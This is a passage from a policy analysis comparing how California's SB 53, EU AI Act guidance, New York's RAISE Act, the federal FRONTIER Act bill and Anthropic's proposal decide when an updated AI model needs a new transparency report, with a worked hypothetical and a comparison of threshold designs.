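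Nearly all the doubtful cases involve modes, variants or unnamed updates. Subscribers got the upgraded Deep Think a week before Google published a card for its underlying model. OpenAI mentioned no separate cards when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it released its November update to chat-latest without describing what had changed. None of these is a proven violation, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies were confident about what "new" means and much less sure about "substantially modified".

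State officials have concentrated on other parts of the law. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reporting, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Later that month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The November lawsuit is about OpenAI's internal testing, and the court can probably decide it without interpreting the release trigger.

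### Why developers usually publish anyway

Fewer reports are missing than the low penalty and small risk of detection might suggest. One likely reason is that publishing takes fairly little extra work for a large developer that has already tested its model. A system card satisfies SB 53, and the same test results can often go into the documents that European rules require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, and suggests that transparency reports may become a normal expectation in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. For example, a bank choosing between two models can ask why only one has a current card. Lawfare notes that the law now compels companies that had not followed good safety practices, such as xAI, to disclose more.

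These pressures are strongest at a launch, when journalists and customers look for the card, and much weaker for an update to a model already in service. OpenAI released two updates to GPT-6 Luna within 22 days in October, and a full round of dangerous-capability tests for every such update would take staff and computing power away from the next model. Each new card also adds statements that the Attorney General could later call misleading. A developer that publishes nothing avoids that risk, although it may face a penalty for the missing report.

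Testing can also bring unwelcome results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" under that policy to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative could have been a costly slowdown. In the account Gallagher quotes, he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Calling an update substantial is a much smaller burden, since SB 53 only requires a report. But the pressure could be similar if the new tests might show that the model had crossed a threshold in the developer's framework, because the developer might then have to add safeguards or withdraw a version customers were already using.

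## How do other laws and proposals draw the line?

Under SB 53, the developer is the first to decide whether an update is substantial. Some lawmakers elsewhere leave it less room.

### One model for life in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, poses this risk. The developer must assess and reduce the risks for as long as the model is in use, so the scope of this duty depends on what counts as one model.

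The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". A developer therefore can't create a new model by fine-tuning or renaming its old one. If Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same pre-training run as Gemini 3 Pro, the Commission would consider them one model, and Google would have to keep that model's documentation up to date.

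The Commission chose this approach because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small model that a developer distills from its own large one might count as a stage in the large model's lifecycle, whereas under SB 53 it is probably a separate model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

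By contrast, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^26 to exceed that threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) emphasizes that the threshold never applies to the original developer.

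The European Commission made the threshold relative because training a large model takes more computing power than training a small one on the same amount of data. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and its *General FAQ* states that outside modifiers become responsible only in "exceptional circumstances".

The threshold falls sharply when the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original took and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This gives a fixed threshold to a company in the position Curl described, which fine-tunes an open-weight model whose developer has not disclosed its training total. But the company could also become responsible for a modification that would have been far below the threshold if the developer had disclosed that total.

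### When the old justification no longer holds

Under the Commission's approach, a developer does not have to classify its own updates as new or modified models, but it still has to know when its account of the risks is out of date. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for this. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, explaining among other things why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined".

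The code's examples include several changes that SB 53 handles badly. One is a material change in capabilities through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". New tools and longer reasoning therefore count, and nobody has to decide whether the software is part of the model. Another is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. The code also treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so a developer that loosens a filter has to consider whether its old justification still holds.

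A developer may have to update the report even if it has not changed the model. A better testing method or a serious accident with a similar model could show that the original assessment was too optimistic. SB 53 has no equivalent, because its release trigger applies only to new or modified models.

Developers normally have a "reasonable" time to update the report, but if they deliberately change a model, they must finish both the risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. They don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They may send the report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if the office considers them to be acting in good faith and they provide an interim version without delay.

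The code also requires a developer to send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with nearly the same three exceptions as in OpenAI's framework. One exception is stricter in the code because it applies only if the model's capabilities have not changed, while OpenAI's applies if they have not changed *materially*. Another covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

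To treat a model as similarly safe or safer, the developer compares it with a reference model that was on the market before the code or has already been through a full assessment. The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, although the developer can disregard small gains that don't materially increase risk. A model that passes doesn't need outside evaluation or a published summary. An update that only made answers shorter should pass easily.

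Under the code, the AI Office receives the full report, but developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore know much more about an updated model than California's Attorney General does, but customers in Europe may know less about it than customers in California.

### New York's use of the California wording

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendments as bringing the law closer to SB 53, which may make it easier for companies to comply with both.

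New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report's contents and deadline are the same as in California, as is the definition of "deploy." The act also requires large developers to describe when their models are "substantially modified enough" to trigger disclosures. Like SB 53, it does not define "substantially modified."

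SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act differ in enforcement. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". That power is probably broad enough to let the office define by rule which modifications are substantial. The office may also consider additional publication requirements, so it could ask for a short notice of smaller updates. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which makes it more expensive to skip reports on a series of updates. The RAISE Act does not create a private right to sue.

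Other states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that share the core priorities of the California and New York laws. If the states used the same wording, a company could publish one report for several of them, but it would face the same uncertainty in each state about which updates require a report.

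### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have attempted a definition in the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Like SB 53, the bill as introduced would require every frontier developer to publish information before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

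The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing a model weight, and adding a new feature.

This definition covers some important changes that SB 53 probably misses. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model it had offered only through its own service. The model would be neither new nor modified under SB 53, even though the company could no longer monitor how people use it or take it back. The July bill would require a new report if the release made a risk assessment necessary. A powerful new scaffold could also qualify as a feature under that bill.

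The July bill's definition seems to leave out further training. A developer that uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at cyberattacks has changed the model, but it may deploy the model exactly as before. But the bill's rule for counting computing power includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, "or other substantial modification", which implies that all further training is substantial. SB 53 has "material" instead of "substantial" in that phrase.

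The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. The criteria could make clear that training counts, though a developer might challenge them in court as going beyond the bill's definition. Large developers would still have to describe their own process for deciding what counts, and an independent auditor would check each year whether they had followed their frameworks.

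Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two competing proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed, developers might therefore have to interpret both SB 53's trigger and a federal one.

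The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. A licensing law like this needs a particularly careful rule for updates, because a developer that misclassifies one could release a model illegally, while under SB 53 it would have failed to publish a document. But a very broad definition would make developers wait for permission to make routine repairs.

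### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would replace the distinction between new and modified models with a comparison of risks. A developer would publish a system card when it deployed a model for general access if, in a listed risk category, the model was "materially more capable than any covered model" the developer had previously deployed or had "materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier model that was at least comparably capable. The listed risks are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate any of the others.

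The safeguards condition covers a change that is hard to classify under SB 53. A developer that removed a biology filter and redeployed the model would need a card, whether the filter was part of the model or separate software. But the proposal doesn't specify whether changing the filter on a model already in service counts as deploying it.

Anthropic's proposal would also require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover all the models a developer serves to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, and would discuss material changes in their capabilities since the last report. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. Anthropic already makes a similar promise in its voluntary policy, so the requirement would be less of a burden for Anthropic than for a rival that has never written one.

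Anthropic's proposal would not require a separate report for some new models that SB 53 covers. Suppose a developer with a powerful flagship model releases a cheaper one that is less dangerous in every category and has equally strong safeguards. SB 53 requires a report on the cheaper model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, while the proposal would leave it to the next six-monthly report. This is defensible, since the public already has an account of a more dangerous model. But customers would lose the basic information about the new model, and a weaker model can still have problems of its own.

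Limited releases would not need a card either, because the rule applies only to general access. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would not need one, although SB 53 probably required a report on it. The rule also compares a new model with any model the developer has "previously deployed", which could include a restricted one. A later public model might then need no card for its capabilities, because selected customers already had a model just as powerful. The condition on safeguards would often still require a card, provided that vetting customers counts as a safeguard.

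Anthropic's proposal covers models above 10^25 operations, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. Its plain-language summary is broader than the provision, calling for a card whenever a developer releases a covered model "or add[s] a major new capability". A legislator who used the proposal would have to choose between the two versions.

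### Hypothetical 6: New agent software and a little more training

Suppose a large developer has published a report on a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. The model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts on a cyberattack test. The developer adds 8 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, an increase of 2 percent, and gives the model new agent software. It keeps the old name and offers the result to everyone. The success rate is now 60 percent. The developer also tests the two changes separately:

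| | Old software | New agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 30% | 45% |
| Retrained weights | 35% | 60% |

Under the narrow reading of SB 53, only the reinforcement learning modified the model. The developer could argue that this training added just 5 points, the gain with the old software. But customers will use the retrained model with the new software, where the training added 15 points. The old report is badly out of date for the version they are getting, so a new one is probably due.

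| Rule | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A report is probably due by release, because of the training |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same, unless New York adopts a rule that changes the answer |
| Commission guidelines | July 2025 | Still the same model, but the developer must keep its documentation current |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | The developer must update its Model Report before release, though it may not have to publish a summary |
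| FRONTIER Act (bill) | July 2026 version | A report is probably due by release, because of the agent software |
| Anthropic's proposal | June 2026 | A system card is due if the model is now materially more capable than any the developer has deployed; otherwise the change can wait for the next risk report |

SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act lead to the same result for different reasons. SB 53 probably would not have required a report if the developer had changed only the software, even though the score would still have risen to 45 percent. The federal definition might not have applied if the developer had only retrained the model. The EU code covers both changes, and because its examples include a material change in capabilities, a developer would struggle to argue that its earlier justification still holds because of its safeguards.

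The result under Anthropic's proposal depends on which other models the developer sells. If the developer already sells a model that succeeds in 70 percent of attempts under the same safeguards, customers of the updated model might wait up to six months to read that its cyber capability has doubled.

Suppose instead that an unrelated company did the reinforcement learning on an open-weight copy. In the EU, its 8 × 10^24 operations would be far below a third of the original total, which is about 1.3 × 10^26. But if the company couldn't find out or estimate that total, the lower threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 would apply, and it would probably become responsible for the modified model.

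### Numbers, tests, schedules and open standards

A numerical threshold is the clearest rule and the easiest to apply, since developers already count their training operations. But a threshold above 2 percent would have missed the update in the hypothetical, and developers could avoid any threshold by splitting their training into rounds unless the rule added the rounds together, as Meta does. A fixed threshold would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. A threshold therefore works best as a presumption that very large updates are substantial.

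Capability tests are closer to what readers of a report want to know. They can measure the combined effect of training, tools and longer reasoning, so a developer gains nothing by moving an improvement from the weights into a scaffold. The main objection is the time they take. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most systemic-risk evaluations, longer than the gap between OpenAI's two October updates to GPT-6 Luna. A quick screen like the one for "similarly safe or safer" models is therefore useful.

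The result of a capability test also depends on the developer's effort, because a company that tests its updated model with poor tools will find little improvement. The EU code tries to prevent this by requiring tests that match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. Legislators can't easily write specific tests into a statute, because models eventually score so well that a test no longer distinguishes them. A capability rule also still needs a word like "materially", so people can still dispute how much change is enough.

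Scheduled reports are the hardest to avoid by classifying an update as minor, because they are due on a fixed date and cover the combined effect of all the small updates since the last report. Anthropic's trigger for system cards needs a schedule alongside it. Otherwise the developer could compare each small update with only the one before it, which would already count as a "previously deployed" model. The workload is also predictable. But readers may have to wait months for a report. With one report in early February 2026 and another in early August, they could have waited until August for an account of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, all released in between. Anthropic accepts that six months may become too long if progress accelerates. A schedule therefore works well as a backstop for small updates but is too slow to be the only rule for large ones.

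SB 53's open standard has advantages that its critics usually understate. Developers can't train a model to stop just short of "substantially modified", because nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. They can still recognize obviously trivial updates quickly. The phrase can also apply to training methods that hadn't been invented in 2025, while companies try different criteria in their frameworks and the public sees which ones work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows the danger of being specific too early. Its definition of the term fits poorly with reinforcement learning, one of the main ways developers improve their models.

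The drawback of a flexible standard is that somebody has to apply it, and in California the developer does that until the Attorney General sues. New York kept the same wording but gave an office the power to issue rules explaining it and to revise them without another vote in the legislature. A New York rule would not bind a California court, but large developers would still have a strong reason to follow it in both states, since few would want to defend two different meanings of the same phrase.
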